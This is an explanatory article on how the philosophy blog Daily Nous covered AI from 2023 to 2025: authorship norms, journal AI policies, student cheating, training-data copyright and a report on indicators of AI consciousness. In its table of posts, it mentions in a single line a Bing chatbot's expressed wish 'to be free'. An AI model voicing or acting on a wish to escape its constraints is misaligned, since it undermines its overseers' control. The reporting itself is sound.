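# Daily Nous on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025

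## The blog, its formats and its group discussions of language models

Daily Nous is a blog of news for and about the philosophy profession. Justin Weinberg, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of South Carolina, started it on 7 March 2014, as he recalled in *Daily Nous Turns 10!* (2024). He still edits it and moderates its comments. From 2023 through 2025 it ran more than fifty posts on artificial intelligence, on subjects ranging from student essays to whether chatbots could be conscious.

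Weinberg describes Daily Nous' public in its *Comments Policy* as "philosophers, academics, students, and other interested parties". Most of the site's posts have nothing to do with AI. In April 2024, for instance, Daily Nous reported the death of Daniel Dennett, a college president's decision to take a political theorist off her courses over a pro-Palestinian blog post, and a week's new entries in online reference works.

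Philosophers get this kind of news from Daily Nous partly, it seems, because few others still supply it. *Philosophical Weblogs*, a list on the philosopher David Chalmers's website, files Daily Nous under blogs on the profession and notes that many of the blogs it lists are inactive or dead. Readers also send in much of the material, and Weinberg was already thanking them for it a month after the launch, in a post titled "One Month!". The older Leiter Reports (2026) is a competitor and still bills itself as the world's most popular philosophy blog. Readers praised Daily Nous warmly on its tenth anniversary, but they are not a representative sample of the profession. Better evidence of its standing in the profession is that scholars take proposals for the whole discipline there. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *Exploring the Future of Philosophy* (2025), sent its readers to a Daily Nous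 article in which Peter Suber, David Weinberger and coauthors asked whether the future of academic philosophy lies in universities.

### What each format can show

A news post reports an event, often in a few lines with a quotation, and is evidence that Weinberg, and sometimes a reader, thought the event worth knowing about. Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude* (2025) is mostly an email from Gus Skorburg, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, who had noticed little discussion among philosophers of the AI company Anthropic and its language model Claude. The absence of a post is harder to interpret. Weinberg says in one of the editor's notes under Daily Nous' *Site Issues* that other considerations can count against posting a newsworthy story.

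In a discussion prompt, Weinberg asks a question and readers answer it in the comments. In *We're Not Ready for the AI on the Horizon*, posted in late 2022, he described a Stanford project that had tested 30 language models on common standards. He suggested that philosophers were giving such systems far less attention than they deserved. In the 13 comments that followed, one reader thought that philosophers had so far worked mainly on privacy and bias, with epistemology and philosophy of language lagging behind. Another, Patrick O'Donnell, argued at essay length that language models do not reason at all. A thread like this is useful for finding arguments, but not for estimating how many philosophers accept them.

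Guest posts give the views of a named author, whom Weinberg introduces. Philosophers On, an occasional series, collects brief thoughts, rather than finished position papers, from several such authors on one current issue. Because an editor invites the contributors, the series shows a range of opinions but not how common each one is. The Heap of Links is weaker evidence still, since it is a running list of items from elsewhere that caught Weinberg's attention, each with a line of comment.

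The comments look most like a poll of the profession, but Weinberg has warned against reading them that way. In Daily Nous' *Discussion About Discussions Here* (2020), he said he had removed the button for liking comments because the tallies reflected only the readers who used it, determined people could vote more than once, and some people formed opinions about philosophers at large from the results. He was also trying out a real-name rule on some political posts, and several untenured commenters replied that they would stop commenting. The present policy encourages real names but allows stable pseudonyms, which keeps junior people in the conversation but makes commenters somewhat less accountable. When Weinberg added a rule against AI-written comments in early 2026, in Daily Nous' *On the Use of AI in Comments*, the philosopher Nicolas Delon replied that the site's real scourge was anonymous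 commenters who smear named ones.

### Philosophers on GPT-3, July 2020

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Weinberg later wrote that most readers of the blog had not heard of GPT-3 when he published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at the University of York, edited the post and wrote one of its nine essays.

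Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, explained how GPT-3 differed from earlier systems. Those usually needed fine-tuning, which is further training on a single task, while GPT-3 could often pick up a task from an instruction and a few examples in the user's prompt. Askell compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, and GPT-3 to a student who wanders into a series of exam rooms, looks at the sample questions and does pretty well in most of them. She gave it examples from a language she had just invented, and it continued the pattern correctly. She had begun to doubt that anyone could easily tell whether it was generalising or recombining material from its training data.

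Chalmers, who works on consciousness at New York University, thought GPT-3 had at least a weak form of intelligence, if behaviour is the measure. He was open to the idea that it was conscious, since he was open to consciousness in a worm with 302 neurons. He thought it did not look much like an agent, because it had no apparent goals beyond completing text. The hard question was whether it understood anything, since it never connected its words to perception or action.

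Chalmers has long argued that physical descriptions capture only structure and dynamics, and that truths about consciousness do not follow from these. A commenter asked how, then, the size and processing of GPT-3 could count in favour of its being conscious. Chalmers put the question to GPT-3, got answers he could endorse after two or three attempts, and added the key point in brackets, that structure can be evidence for consciousness even if it does not constitute it. The number of parameters was not a good reason to believe GPT-3 conscious, but it was part of a good reason not to rule the idea out.

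Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at Edinburgh, denied that GPT-3 understood anything. She argued that understanding is a lifelong labour of building and repairing the connections that make up a shared world, and that GPT-3 had no history and no project. Her example was an essay on machine consciousness in which GPT-3 reversed its position every few sentences. Current models easily hold a position through a long essay, so the example no longer applies to them. Her thesis does not depend on it, since on her account no isolated performance, however coherent, would amount to understanding. Carlos Montemayor reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that human communication rests on joint attention between creatures with needs, and that GPT-3 had neither.

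Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies deep learning, gave the most technical reply, in the comments. He objected to the picture of GPT-3 as mindless statistics. He pointed out that while predicting the next word, the model builds many internal representations of every word before it, and a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the representations that are relevant to the prediction. For example, a user might write that Bob has died and that the two of them used to talk and play Frisbee. The model generates a reply that Bob was a great man, and the user answers that Bob was a dog. The weight then shifts from the talking to the Frisbee, and the model's later text suits a dog. Buckner left open how close this comes to human attention, but thought it closer than some of the essays implied.

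The remaining contributors wrote about society. Zimmermann argued that GPT-3 reproduced the biases of its training text, and that a better technical fix would still yield unjust results in an unjust world. Justin Khoo held that bots have no thoughts to communicate, so free speech does not protect their output and even gives governments a reason to regulate it. C. Thi Nguyen expected companies to train artistic machines on whatever is easy to count, such as clicks. Regina Rini wondered what writing online would be like once readers could no longer tell, or no longer cared, whether a person had written the words. Henry Shevlin predicted friendships and love affairs with such systems, and perhaps demands for their rights. Teaching, which later took up more of the blog's AI coverage than any other subject, came up only in half a sentence by Shevlin on cheating and in a comment from a reader who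 thought the take-home essay was "already on thin ice".

### The group post of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Peters 2023). It was a chatbot built on a model of the GPT-3 family, and anyone could talk to it in a browser. Readers already knew that such systems existed when Zimmermann edited a second group post, "Philosophers on Next-Generation Large Language Models", in March 2023. She and Rini wrote again, joined by Abeba Birhane, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Fintan Mallory, Eric Schwitzgebel, Luke Stark and Karina Vold. The exact day of the post is uncertain, because Kasirzadeh's reprint of her essay gives 16 March, while Schwitzgebel's gives 14 March and is itself dated that day.

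Kasirzadeh (2023) opened *ChatGPT, Large Language Technologies, and the Bumpy Road of Benefiting Humanity* with two fluent ChatGPT summaries. One summarized an argument that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supposedly made in 2018, and the other a speech by Chalmers to the United Nations in 2019. Altman had made no such argument, and there is no public record of the speech. One of the references ChatGPT supplied led to an unrelated paper and another to a missing page. Kasirzadeh used these errors to warn about misinformation and the time people would lose checking what the chatbot told them.

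Kasirzadeh's broader criticism was of OpenAI's promise of an artificial general intelligence that "benefits all of humanity". She argued that human values conflict and that a system may not be able to be both maximally helpful and maximally harmless, so someone has to choose the trade-off, and it matters whose values that choice favours and on what grounds. She called the promise empty as long as people lack a nuanced idea of what "humanity" means, at a time of widening global inequality and threats to human existence. She used ChatGPT for simple code, emails and gift ideas, and she welcomed research on safety, but she wanted standards to separate well-researched questions from merely speculative ones.

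In the essay he reprinted as *Don't Create AI Systems of Disputable Moral Status (Redux)* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that reasonable people will probably soon disagree about whether certain AI systems deserve moral consideration, because experts on consciousness disagree widely and some of their theories imply that conscious AI is near. If society waits for consensus before protecting these systems, it may meanwhile commit the equivalent of slavery and murder on a huge scale, but if it protects them as soon as there is a reasonable case, it may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests. He thinks getting the policy exactly right would take amazing luck. He concludes that engineers should build only systems that plainly lack moral status, with an interface that makes this clear, or systems whose moral status all reasonable people can accept.

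Readers of Schwitzgebel's own blog raised two objections. Richard Chappell objected that avoiding mistakes is not a worthy goal in itself. If creating such systems would benefit humanity even though people treated them better than necessary, he argued, the unnecessary kindness would be no reason against creating them. Another commenter doubted that anyone could get from plainly mindless machines to plainly minded ones without building disputable ones along the way. Schwitzgebel found this partly persuasive and allowed that a sufficiently important goal might outweigh his principle. He also said that the language models of the day were not yet disputable enough for the principle to apply to them. His reply does not specify how much disagreement among experts would be enough, which limits the principle's immediate use.

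Zimmermann, Khoo and Nguyen had already written about power and justice in 2020, so ethics did not replace the philosophy of mind. Judging by these two essays, the later group dealt more closely with the technology as it was being built and sold. In 2020 Askell suggested that asking about the moral status of such models might be premature, though probably harmless. Three years later Schwitzgebel proposed a rule for engineers. The first group had mostly asked what GPT-3 was and where it might lead, while Kasirzadeh checked a widely used product against its seller's claims.

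### What the tagged posts were about

The posts tagged "large language models" are a rough guide to what Daily Nous covered on the subject. Of the latest 36, one dates from early 2026 and asks whether artificial general intelligence has arrived. The oldest, on teaching and bullshit, almost certainly dates from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, around December 2022. Excluding these two leaves 34 posts from 2023 to 2025. The table sorts them by subject, based on their titles and opening lines, and lists each post only once.

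| Subject | Posts | What the posts concern |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and universities | 15 | cheating and detection, assignments, classroom tools, syllabi, campus policy |
| Research and publishing | 7 | journal norms, refereeing, models as aids to philosophy, philosophers' texts as training data |
| Minds and character of AI | 4 | consciousness, wellbeing, meaning, Claude |
| New models in general | 3 | the 2023 group post, models that handle images, a Bing chatbot's wish "to be free" |
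| Philosophers' own AI ventures | 2 | a reading service, Luciano Floridi's "ExTRA" |
| Work and the humanities | 2 | the professions, self-cultivation |
| AI risk | 1 | the petition to pause the training of the most powerful systems |

Some posts could arguably be classified differently. The teaching row includes a list of syllabi for courses about AI, a plan to make the California State University system "AI-powered", and a Boston University dean's suggestion that AI could stand in for striking teaching assistants. Without these, the row would still be the largest group by a wide margin, with twelve posts on how to teach students who have access to a chatbot.

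Weinberg applied the "large language models" tag unevenly, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the coverage. In 2023 Daily Nous put Dennett's warning about "counterfeit people", a post on GPT-4 and intelligence, and a guest post on how to tell whether an AI is conscious under "artificial intelligence" alone. The omissions are greater later on. Of nineteen entries from mid-2025 to early 2026 listed under another AI tag, seventeen lack the "large language models" tag. At most four of the seventeen are about teaching. Six concern research and publishing, including the journal *Ethics*' policy on AI and a discussion of how much AI philosophers may use in their own work. Three concern AI minds or character, including Schneider's *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*. The tag therefore exaggerates the share of coverage about teaching, at least for the second half of 2025.

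It also leaves out institutional news. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Nick Bostrom and others studied threats to human survival, closed in April 2024. The post on the closure does not appear under "large language models" or among that spring's entries under "artificial intelligence".

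## Acceptable use of language models in philosophy

Philosophers arguing on Daily Nous about using language models often treat authorship, assistance and cheating as one issue, though they are separate. Authorship concerns who is responsible for a text, and assistance concerns what help a writer may take. Whether something is cheating depends on why the teacher set the assignment, since a student who has a chatbot do the exercise misses the practice it was meant to provide. A professor can take responsibility for every line of a paper that a model helped to write. A student who checks every claim in a chatbot's essay can take responsibility for it too, but may still have learned very little about writing one.

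### Who can be an author

Weinberg raised the question of authorship in Daily Nous' *Norms for Publishing Work Created with AI* (2023), two months after ChatGPT came out. The editors of *Nature* had just announced that they would not accept a language model as an author, because an author is accountable for the work, and that researchers should document any use of one. Weinberg agreed that journals should not ban the tools, since a ban would fail and lead people to hide their use. He found the disclosure rule reasonable but vague. He also asked whether authors should disclose the interests of the company behind the model, which can build its own constraints and tendencies into the output.

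Daily Nous readers disagreed about whether language models raised a new problem. One, who had worked in bioethics for many years, thought the old norms were enough. This reader argued that a model's words come from a source other than the author, so the author should quote and cite them, and a journal should ban for life anyone whose published paper is found to break this rule. Another reader answered that grammar checkers had already blurred the line between an author's words and a tool's, and that philosophers now faced a sorites paradox, like the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. The bioethicist's rule works well for pasted text, but it doesn't settle whose words they are when someone reads a model's answer, sleeps on it and then writes from memory.

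*Norms for publishing with AI*, in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, cites the post while working out the journal's own position. The editor thought that researchers writing in a foreign language might benefit most from AI tools.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) sets standards that many philosophy journals and their publishers draw on. On 13 February 2023, COPE (2023) declared that AI tools cannot be authors, mainly because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. It added that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Human authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they remain responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts a tool produced. Daily Nous reported the ruling under the headline "COPE: AI Tools Aren't Authors. Philosophers: Not So Fast".

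The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin had already criticised *Nature*'s version of the rule in *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023), a report from the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. They proposed two tests for when a writer must credit an AI. The first, continuity, is how much of the AI's contribution survives into the finished work. The second, creditworthiness, is whether a human would normally get academic credit for the same contribution. COPE noted their view in a news update that spring, including their point that much of what people ask of AI is no more significant than what they already hand to editing tools or other people. COPE also mentioned a journal that had listed ChatGPT as an author and then issued a correction moving it to the acknowledgements.

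Jenkins and Lin's tests measure contribution, while COPE's main reason for excluding AIs concerns responsibility. A model could pass both tests and still be unable to answer a critic. Defeating COPE's argument directly requires denying that authors must be answerable, as Neil Levy does in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. He argues that the sciences don't require this of human authors, so COPE can keep the criterion and exclude AIs only by substantially revising existing practice. His argument has less force in philosophy, where most papers have a single author who plainly answers for the whole paper. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) offers a way to keep accountability without settling who wrote what. A named guarantor checks and approves the manuscript, however much of it a model drafted, and takes the blame for any fabricated references.

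*Ethics*, a journal of moral, political and legal philosophy, adopted COPE's position on authorship in late 2025 and went further on plagiarism. Under the policy, which Weinberg reproduced in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025), authors commit plagiarism if they present a model's sentences or its list of objections as their own. They must disclose which tools they used and how. Disclosure may not be enough, because the model may have picked up an objection from a philosopher whose work was in its training data, and the author may need to find and cite that philosopher. The editors say they value an author's own ideas more and, other things being equal, may find a paper less publishable if its content came from elsewhere.

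Fritz Allhoff thought the demand to trace sources went too far. He pointed out that people often get ideas from conversations they never cite, and that one can ask ChatGPT where an objection comes from and then look up the references. Daniel Weltman doubted that a model could accurately report its sources, because the process that turns training text into output obscures the connection between them. If Weltman is right, Allhoff's method can still turn up someone who made the same objection, but not necessarily the person the model got it from.

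Martin Peterson put a harder case to Douglas Portmore of Notre Dame, the editor-in-chief of *Ethics*. In it, a philosopher can solve an urgent problem only with an AI that checks an argument too complex for any human to follow, and lists the AI as a coauthor. Portmore confirmed that the journal would not publish the paper. The concern about responsibility has some force here, because the human author would be vouching for reasoning that no human had understood.

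Enforcing such rules is difficult. In Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals* (2024), associate editors of the journal *Dialectica* asked what to do about submissions they suspected a model had written. Detection tools were unreliable, and the companies behind them might use the manuscripts for training. In late 2025 Daily Nous ran "Reviewing an LLM-written paper", a guest post by a philosopher who had noticed something odd about a paper he was refereeing. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports that COPE advises editors not to reject a paper solely because they suspect undisclosed AI use, but to ask the authors about it and reject the paper if the answers do not satisfy them. Some referees want to be tougher. Under Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one commenter suggested recommending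 rejection without comments, so that nobody could feed the comments back into the model to produce the next draft.

### How much help is acceptable

Portmore's first version of the *Ethics* guidelines was stricter about minor uses of AI. In the editorial that Weinberg quoted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Portmore wanted authors to put any text borrowed from an AI in quotation marks, and to acknowledge an AI even if it had only edited their prose, as they would a copyeditor.

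Brian Weatherson objected that nobody treats human help this way. Most papers come from graduate students or recent graduates, whose supervisors have often suggested rewordings, and no one expects a student to put those words in quotation marks and cite the meeting. He argued that anyone who wants the stricter rule for chatbots must either demand the same of students or explain why a chatbot's advice is different in kind. David Wallace said he suggested wordings to his students all the time and considered it part of his job.

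The replies mostly tried to show a difference. One commenter, Kimberly, said that a supervisor's feedback still leaves the student to interpret it and do the writing, while a chatbot can supply a finished block of text. Weatherson agreed about whole paragraphs, but not about a reworded sentence. Another commenter, NoNayNever, thought Portmore too lenient, arguing that a model that answers objections to a thesis is defending it, which is the author's job. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disclosure makes any use acceptable, but it concerns arguments and doesn't refute Weatherson's point about wording.

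The official policy dropped the explicit demand in Portmore's first version that authors acknowledge AI editing. In the comments on the policy, Daily Nous readers asked Portmore about an awkward sentence that ChatGPT had helped to fix. He answered that this was like using a thesaurus or a copyeditor, and that an author who did not mention it would not be dishonest. Kenny Easwaran described a published paper in which Claude had written the code for most of the diagrams from his verbal descriptions. Portmore thought that, under the policy, Easwaran should disclose this. Few readers would have guessed from the policy itself that the two cases differ. Weinberg's own rule for comments on Daily Nous is closer to Portmore's first version, since commenters may use AI for minor editing only if they identify the text and the tool.

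The *Ethics* rules for referees are simpler. Referees must base their reports on their own reading. They must not use an AI summary, let a model write any part of the assessment, or upload a manuscript to a service that cannot keep it confidential. When the draft came out, Chappell had defended some AI use. He wanted referees to use a model to check that their objections were fair. He also argued that confidentiality protects authors from being scooped or embarrassed, and that training a model on one more document is unlikely to do either. Easwaran agreed for most of philosophy, but thought that an AI company might well want early access to a paper on a topic such as testing AI systems for consciousness. In *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (Daily Nous, 2026), Weinberg told referees not to hand the work to an AI, and warned that imagined cases of permissible use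 are of limited help in choosing rules for many different people.

In an August 2025 post, "The Ethics of Using AI in Philosophical Research", Weinberg asked readers how much use is acceptable. A month later, in *GPT-5’s Ethics Guidelines for Using It in Philosophical Research*, Weinberg (2025) published rules written by the model. A reader had tried something similar in 2023, asking ChatGPT for an essay on publishing norms. ChatGPT's essay recommended transparency, originality and a central role for human philosophers. It also recommended that authors describe the model's training data, which ordinary users of ChatGPT could not do. Guidelines like these may be a useful checklist, but they are not evidence of what philosophers accept.

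Much of the disagreement is about what philosophical research is for. Dan Kaufman (2026), who opposes AI in research, complains that its advocates treat research as a way to accumulate important truths, no matter how anyone arrives at them. Easwaran's view in the *Ethics* thread is more moderate than the one Kaufman criticises. He thinks if wording mainly serves to convey a further meaning, a writer may as well choose from alternatives listed by a model. Another commenter had seen an awkward sentence as a chance to practise writing. Both can be right about different writers, but a journal can judge only the paper it receives.

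In December 2024, philosophers disagreed about how good language models had become at philosophy. Rebecca Lowe, who has a philosophy PhD from King's College London, had been talking philosophy with o1, then OpenAI's newest model. In the passage Weinberg quoted in Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), she said that many of her discussions with professional philosophers had been much less philosophical than these chats, and many others much more so. A philosopher's reply, *Doctor gpt* (2024), called the PhD claim ridiculous. It described commenters on Daily Nous who met every criticism by saying that the critic had not paid for the latest version, an answer they can give as long as new versions keep coming. Its author was more struck by how many philosophers turned out to use the models in their daily research.

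Earlier that year, in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) had reported a much cooler response. They interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American departments, and had those with little experience of language models try GPT-4 on a topic of their choice. None thought the models could reliably help with the hard parts of their thinking. The philosophers found the models too neutral and too servile, and one called them "cowardly". The interviews do not refute Lowe, who used a newer model and had looked for ways to get the best out of it. But her conversations are also weak evidence for her claim, because a good conversation doesn't require the long piece of original work that a doctorate does.

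### Students and cheating

The first teaching posts dealt with cheating as a practical problem. "Teaching Philosophy in a World with ChatGPT" conceded that teachers could not make a whole course cheatproof, but held that they could make cheating harder. Weinberg reposted it on Daily Nous for a new semester so that readers could share what they were changing. "The AI-Immune Assignment Challenge" came from AutomatED, a guide to AI for professors run by Graham Clay, who has a PhD in philosophy. A guest post, "Policing Is Not Pedagogy", took a different view, and Daily Nous quoted its author as saying that ChatGPT had shown many teachers that "we need to be better teachers, not better cops".

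Those who want to prevent chatbot use and those who want to improve learning may recommend the same changes. A teacher might replace a take-home essay with a class discussion because students can't use a chatbot during it, or because they learn more from it. The reason matters when the two goals conflict. If an essay is meant to give students practice in building an argument, replacing it with a memory test prevents chatbot use but also removes that practice. Protection against chatbot use is also temporary, since the models keep improving.

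In 2024 Daily Nous relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had developed an accurate detector of ChatGPT's writing and kept it secret for two years. Teachers had to rely on less reliable tools and their own suspicions while a growing number of students used chatbots. An earlier survey had found that 30 percent of college students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and Weinberg had no doubt that the share had risen since.

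By 2025 some of the teachers quoted on the blog sounded worn out. One had believed that teacher and students were engaged in a shared pursuit, but wrote that this faith "has been obliterated". Another said that every professor they knew had wasted countless hours of 2024 on AI cheating, and called it "a miserable war of attrition". Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, identifies them as Troy Jollimore and Regina Rini. Two writers are too few to show what most teachers thought, and that year Daily Nous also ran a guest post on an AI tool for teaching students to disagree constructively. But for these two, at least, doubt about whether teachers and students still wanted the same thing had replaced the earlier question of how to adapt assignments.

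According to Daily Nous' *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?* (2026), Edinburgh's philosophy department prohibits AI in assessed work by default, including automated paraphrasing, but individual instructors may set other rules and disability accommodations can override the ban.

University administrators, by contrast, have sometimes promoted the use of AI. California State University's chancellor announced that its 23 universities would become "AI-powered", and a commenter on the *Ethics* policy noted that faculty and students there have ChatGPT accounts under a contract with OpenAI. In 2024 a dean at Boston University recommended replacing striking teaching assistants with AI. Weinberg, reporting this on Daily Nous with evident disbelief, stressed that the dean and the university were real. The objections to the dean's proposal have to be that students would get worse teaching, or that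 a university should not use a machine to get around a strike. The charge of cheating does not fit, since teaching assistants do not work in order to practise the job.

### When the argument comes from a model

Suppose a philosopher asks a model for an argument against a well-known view, gets a good one, and writes the paper entirely in her own words. By COPE's standards, she is the only author. She can answer for the paper because she understands the argument and can defend it, but she has to say what the model did.

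Jenkins and Lin's tests give the model more credit, because its whole argument remains in the paper and a colleague who had supplied it could expect at least a prominent acknowledgement. At *Ethics*, the author would commit plagiarism if she presented the argument as hers, since the journal's policy counts even a borrowed list of objections as plagiarism. Portmore's allowance for editing would not help her, because it covers only rewording an author's own ideas. She may submit the paper if she discloses the model's part and looks for an earlier human source, but the editors may well prefer a paper by someone else.

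If an author develops an argument with a language model and then rewrites all the prose herself, nobody will find out unless she discloses it, since a detector can examine only the prose. Loi argues that she also has good reason not to disclose it. Journals demand disclosure, but reviewers may dismiss an openly AI-assisted paper as "slop", and the more important the paper, the more its author has to lose. She can also sincerely remember the early work with the model as scaffolding. Loi offers this as a plausible account of how authors behave, but gives no data. He wrote the article with extensive AI help, which he documented in detail. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026) likewise doubted that the disclosure rule at *Ethics* could work.

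If she were a student, the answer would depend on the assignment. One meant to teach her to find arguments would have failed, however well she wrote the essay, but one meant to teach clear exposition might have worked, although what she did would still break the default rule at Edinburgh.

In the opposite case, in 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he explained that he had worked like a heavy-handed supervisor, developing some of the arguments, correcting errors and approving the drafts. The article is better evidence of what a model can do in philosophy than Lowe's conversations were, though it also had an expert's corrections. Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the journal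 banned AI-authored content after some weeks of public discussion.

The two papers should arguably be treated differently. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have a reason to take a respected colleague's own writing seriously because the colleague had to work at choosing the words, while a person who approves a model's text may only have assented to it afterwards. The philosopher who wrote up the model's argument had to think it through line by line, which gives readers some reason to trust her judgement of it, though she still owes them an account of where it came from.

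### Philosophers' books as training data

Developers also train language models on philosophers' writing, often without asking them. In 2023 Daily Nous reported that philosophy sites were in a Google dataset used to train some language models. In 2024 it asked authors whether their contracts allowed publishers to license their books to developers of such models. Authors who have signed those rights away may have no say in whether their books are licensed.

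In autumn 2025 Daily Nous told readers that Anthropic might owe them money, because it had settled a copyright lawsuit by agreeing to compensate authors whose books it had used to train its AI. A later post, "Copyright, Publishers, and Your Anthropic Payout", dated the announcement to October, but a commenter on Portmore's draft had linked to a 5 September *New York Times* story about the settlement.

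That commenter, who used the name EuroAmerican, was arguing with Chappell about whether authors have any claim here worth protecting. On Daily Nous, Chappell dismissed much of the concern about copyright as "fetishism", and in a piece he linked to, he had compared the charge that AI is theft with the charge that taxation is theft. He thought that calling a practice theft was no serious objection if it served the greater good. EuroAmerican accepted the point about taxes but rejected the comparison, on the grounds that taxes are legitimate partly because a government under some democratic control collects them, and that the AI companies met no comparable standard.

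## Whether AI systems are conscious or have wellbeing

Nearly everyone in the disputes over authorship and copyright treated language models as tools. Other Daily Nous posts were about whether anything could be good or bad for the systems themselves.

These discussions involve four ideas that are easy to confuse. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, a definition from Thomas Nagel's paper about bats. General intelligence is competence at a wide range of tasks. Wellbeing is how well or badly things go for a subject. A being has moral standing if others must take its interests into account for its own sake. Fish, for instance, may well be conscious, but they are not generally intelligent, and their moral standing is debatable.

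Philosophers also disagree about what gives a being moral standing. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3*, some think consciousness is enough. Others require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, while some think certain desires or kinds of agency could be enough without consciousness. The institute doubts that any existing AI has moral standing if consciousness is required, but if desires are enough, the answer depends on whether a machine can have them.

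### The indicator report

On 1 September 2023 Daily Nous ran a guest post by Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, and Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety. The post summarised a long report that Long and Patrick Butlin of Oxford led, with 17 coauthors including neuroscientists, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Schwitzgebel.

In *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, Simon and Long aimed for reasonable confidence rather than certainty, and relied on three working assumptions. First, they assumed computational functionalism, the view that a brain is conscious because of the computation it performs. Second, they assumed that neuroscientists' theories of consciousness are broadly on the right track, so that at least some of the conditions they call necessary really are. Third, they adopted what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a theory-heavy method,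 which means looking inside a system for functions like those the theories associate with consciousness. How confident we should be that a system is conscious then depends on how similar the functions are, how strong the evidence for the theory is and how likely computational functionalism is to be true. Simon and Long distrusted behavioural tests because a chatbot can imitate human conversation whether or not it is conscious.

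They concentrated on five theories:

- Recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to feedback in perception, where later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones.
- According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the brain's many specialised modules.
- On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state.
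- Predictive processing describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors.
- Attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention.

The researchers drew indicators from each theory, meaning conditions that a system must meet to be conscious if that theory is true. They put all the indicators on one checklist without choosing between the theories, and included some for agency and embodiment. They proposed that the more indicators a system meets, the more confident people can be that it is conscious.

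None of the systems examined met every indicator, but none of the indicators looked impossible to build into a system in the near future. Missing some indicators does not rule out consciousness. If global workspace theory is true, a system that meets that theory's indicators is conscious even if it meets none of the other theories' indicators. The finding about what could be built is also limited, since Simon and Long did not describe any system that would meet all the indicators at once.

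Their main example was the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a running record called the residual stream and adds its results before the next layer runs. The stream somewhat resembles a global workspace because all the layers share it, but the theory requires both a set of distinct modules and a workspace that broadcasts to all of them. If each module sits within a single layer, the broadcast is not global, because the stream runs in one direction and nothing a late layer writes can reach the earlier ones. If each module is spread over many layers, the residual stream that connects its parts belongs to the module, so there is no separate workspace for the modules to share.

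The model also lacks the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires. A chatbot reads back each word it has written before producing the next, but this loop of sorts runs through the text already written, not between stages of perception. Simon and Long also reported on Perceiver, a related design that did better but still failed on global broadcast, and on systems that controlled robots or simulated bodies. They compared asking whether AI is conscious to asking whether organisms are, since the answer probably depends on which one.

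### What the commenters objected to

Ian Douglas Rushlau thought that nobody could recognise consciousness in a machine without an agreed definition of it. Simon answered that people can often recognise things they cannot define, and that there is fairly clear agreement on phenomenal consciousness in Nagel's sense. Rushlau then asked whether a creature that feels hunger, but is not aware of itself as the one who is hungry, is conscious at all. Simon did not reply. The answer depends on which theory of consciousness is right, since higher-order theories come close to requiring such self-awareness and recurrent processing theory does not.

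Rushlau also cited decades of research on embodied cognition, according to which consciousness depends on a body moving in its surroundings, and said that AI has no senses. Simon replied that the report covers embodiment and agency. Easwaran pointed out that self-driving cars and robot dogs plausibly do have senses. If Rushlau is right about bodies, that counts against chatbots being conscious but doesn't rule out conscious robots.

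Marcus Arvan accepted that consciousness might be a matter of computation but suspected that it might require analogue computation, which uses continuously varying quantities, while digital computation uses discrete ones. Simon was willing to count this as a form of computational functionalism. He added that if a digital machine can run or approximate the same computation, the brain's being analogue is only a matter of how it implements the algorithm. He was also not sure that a need for analogue hardware would delay conscious AI by much.

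Will Fleisher worried that all five theories behind the checklist might be false, in which case their indicators would reveal little. He added that the theories are rivals, so a feature that suggests consciousness if one of them is true could be evidence against consciousness overall. Simon replied that the theories disagree mostly about which states of a conscious creature are conscious, whereas the report concerns which systems are conscious at all. He also noted that humans meet all the indicators, so the indicators do not count against one another. The human case shows that the indicators can occur together, but the checklist also depends on a system with four of them being more likely to be conscious than a system with two, which the human case does not show.

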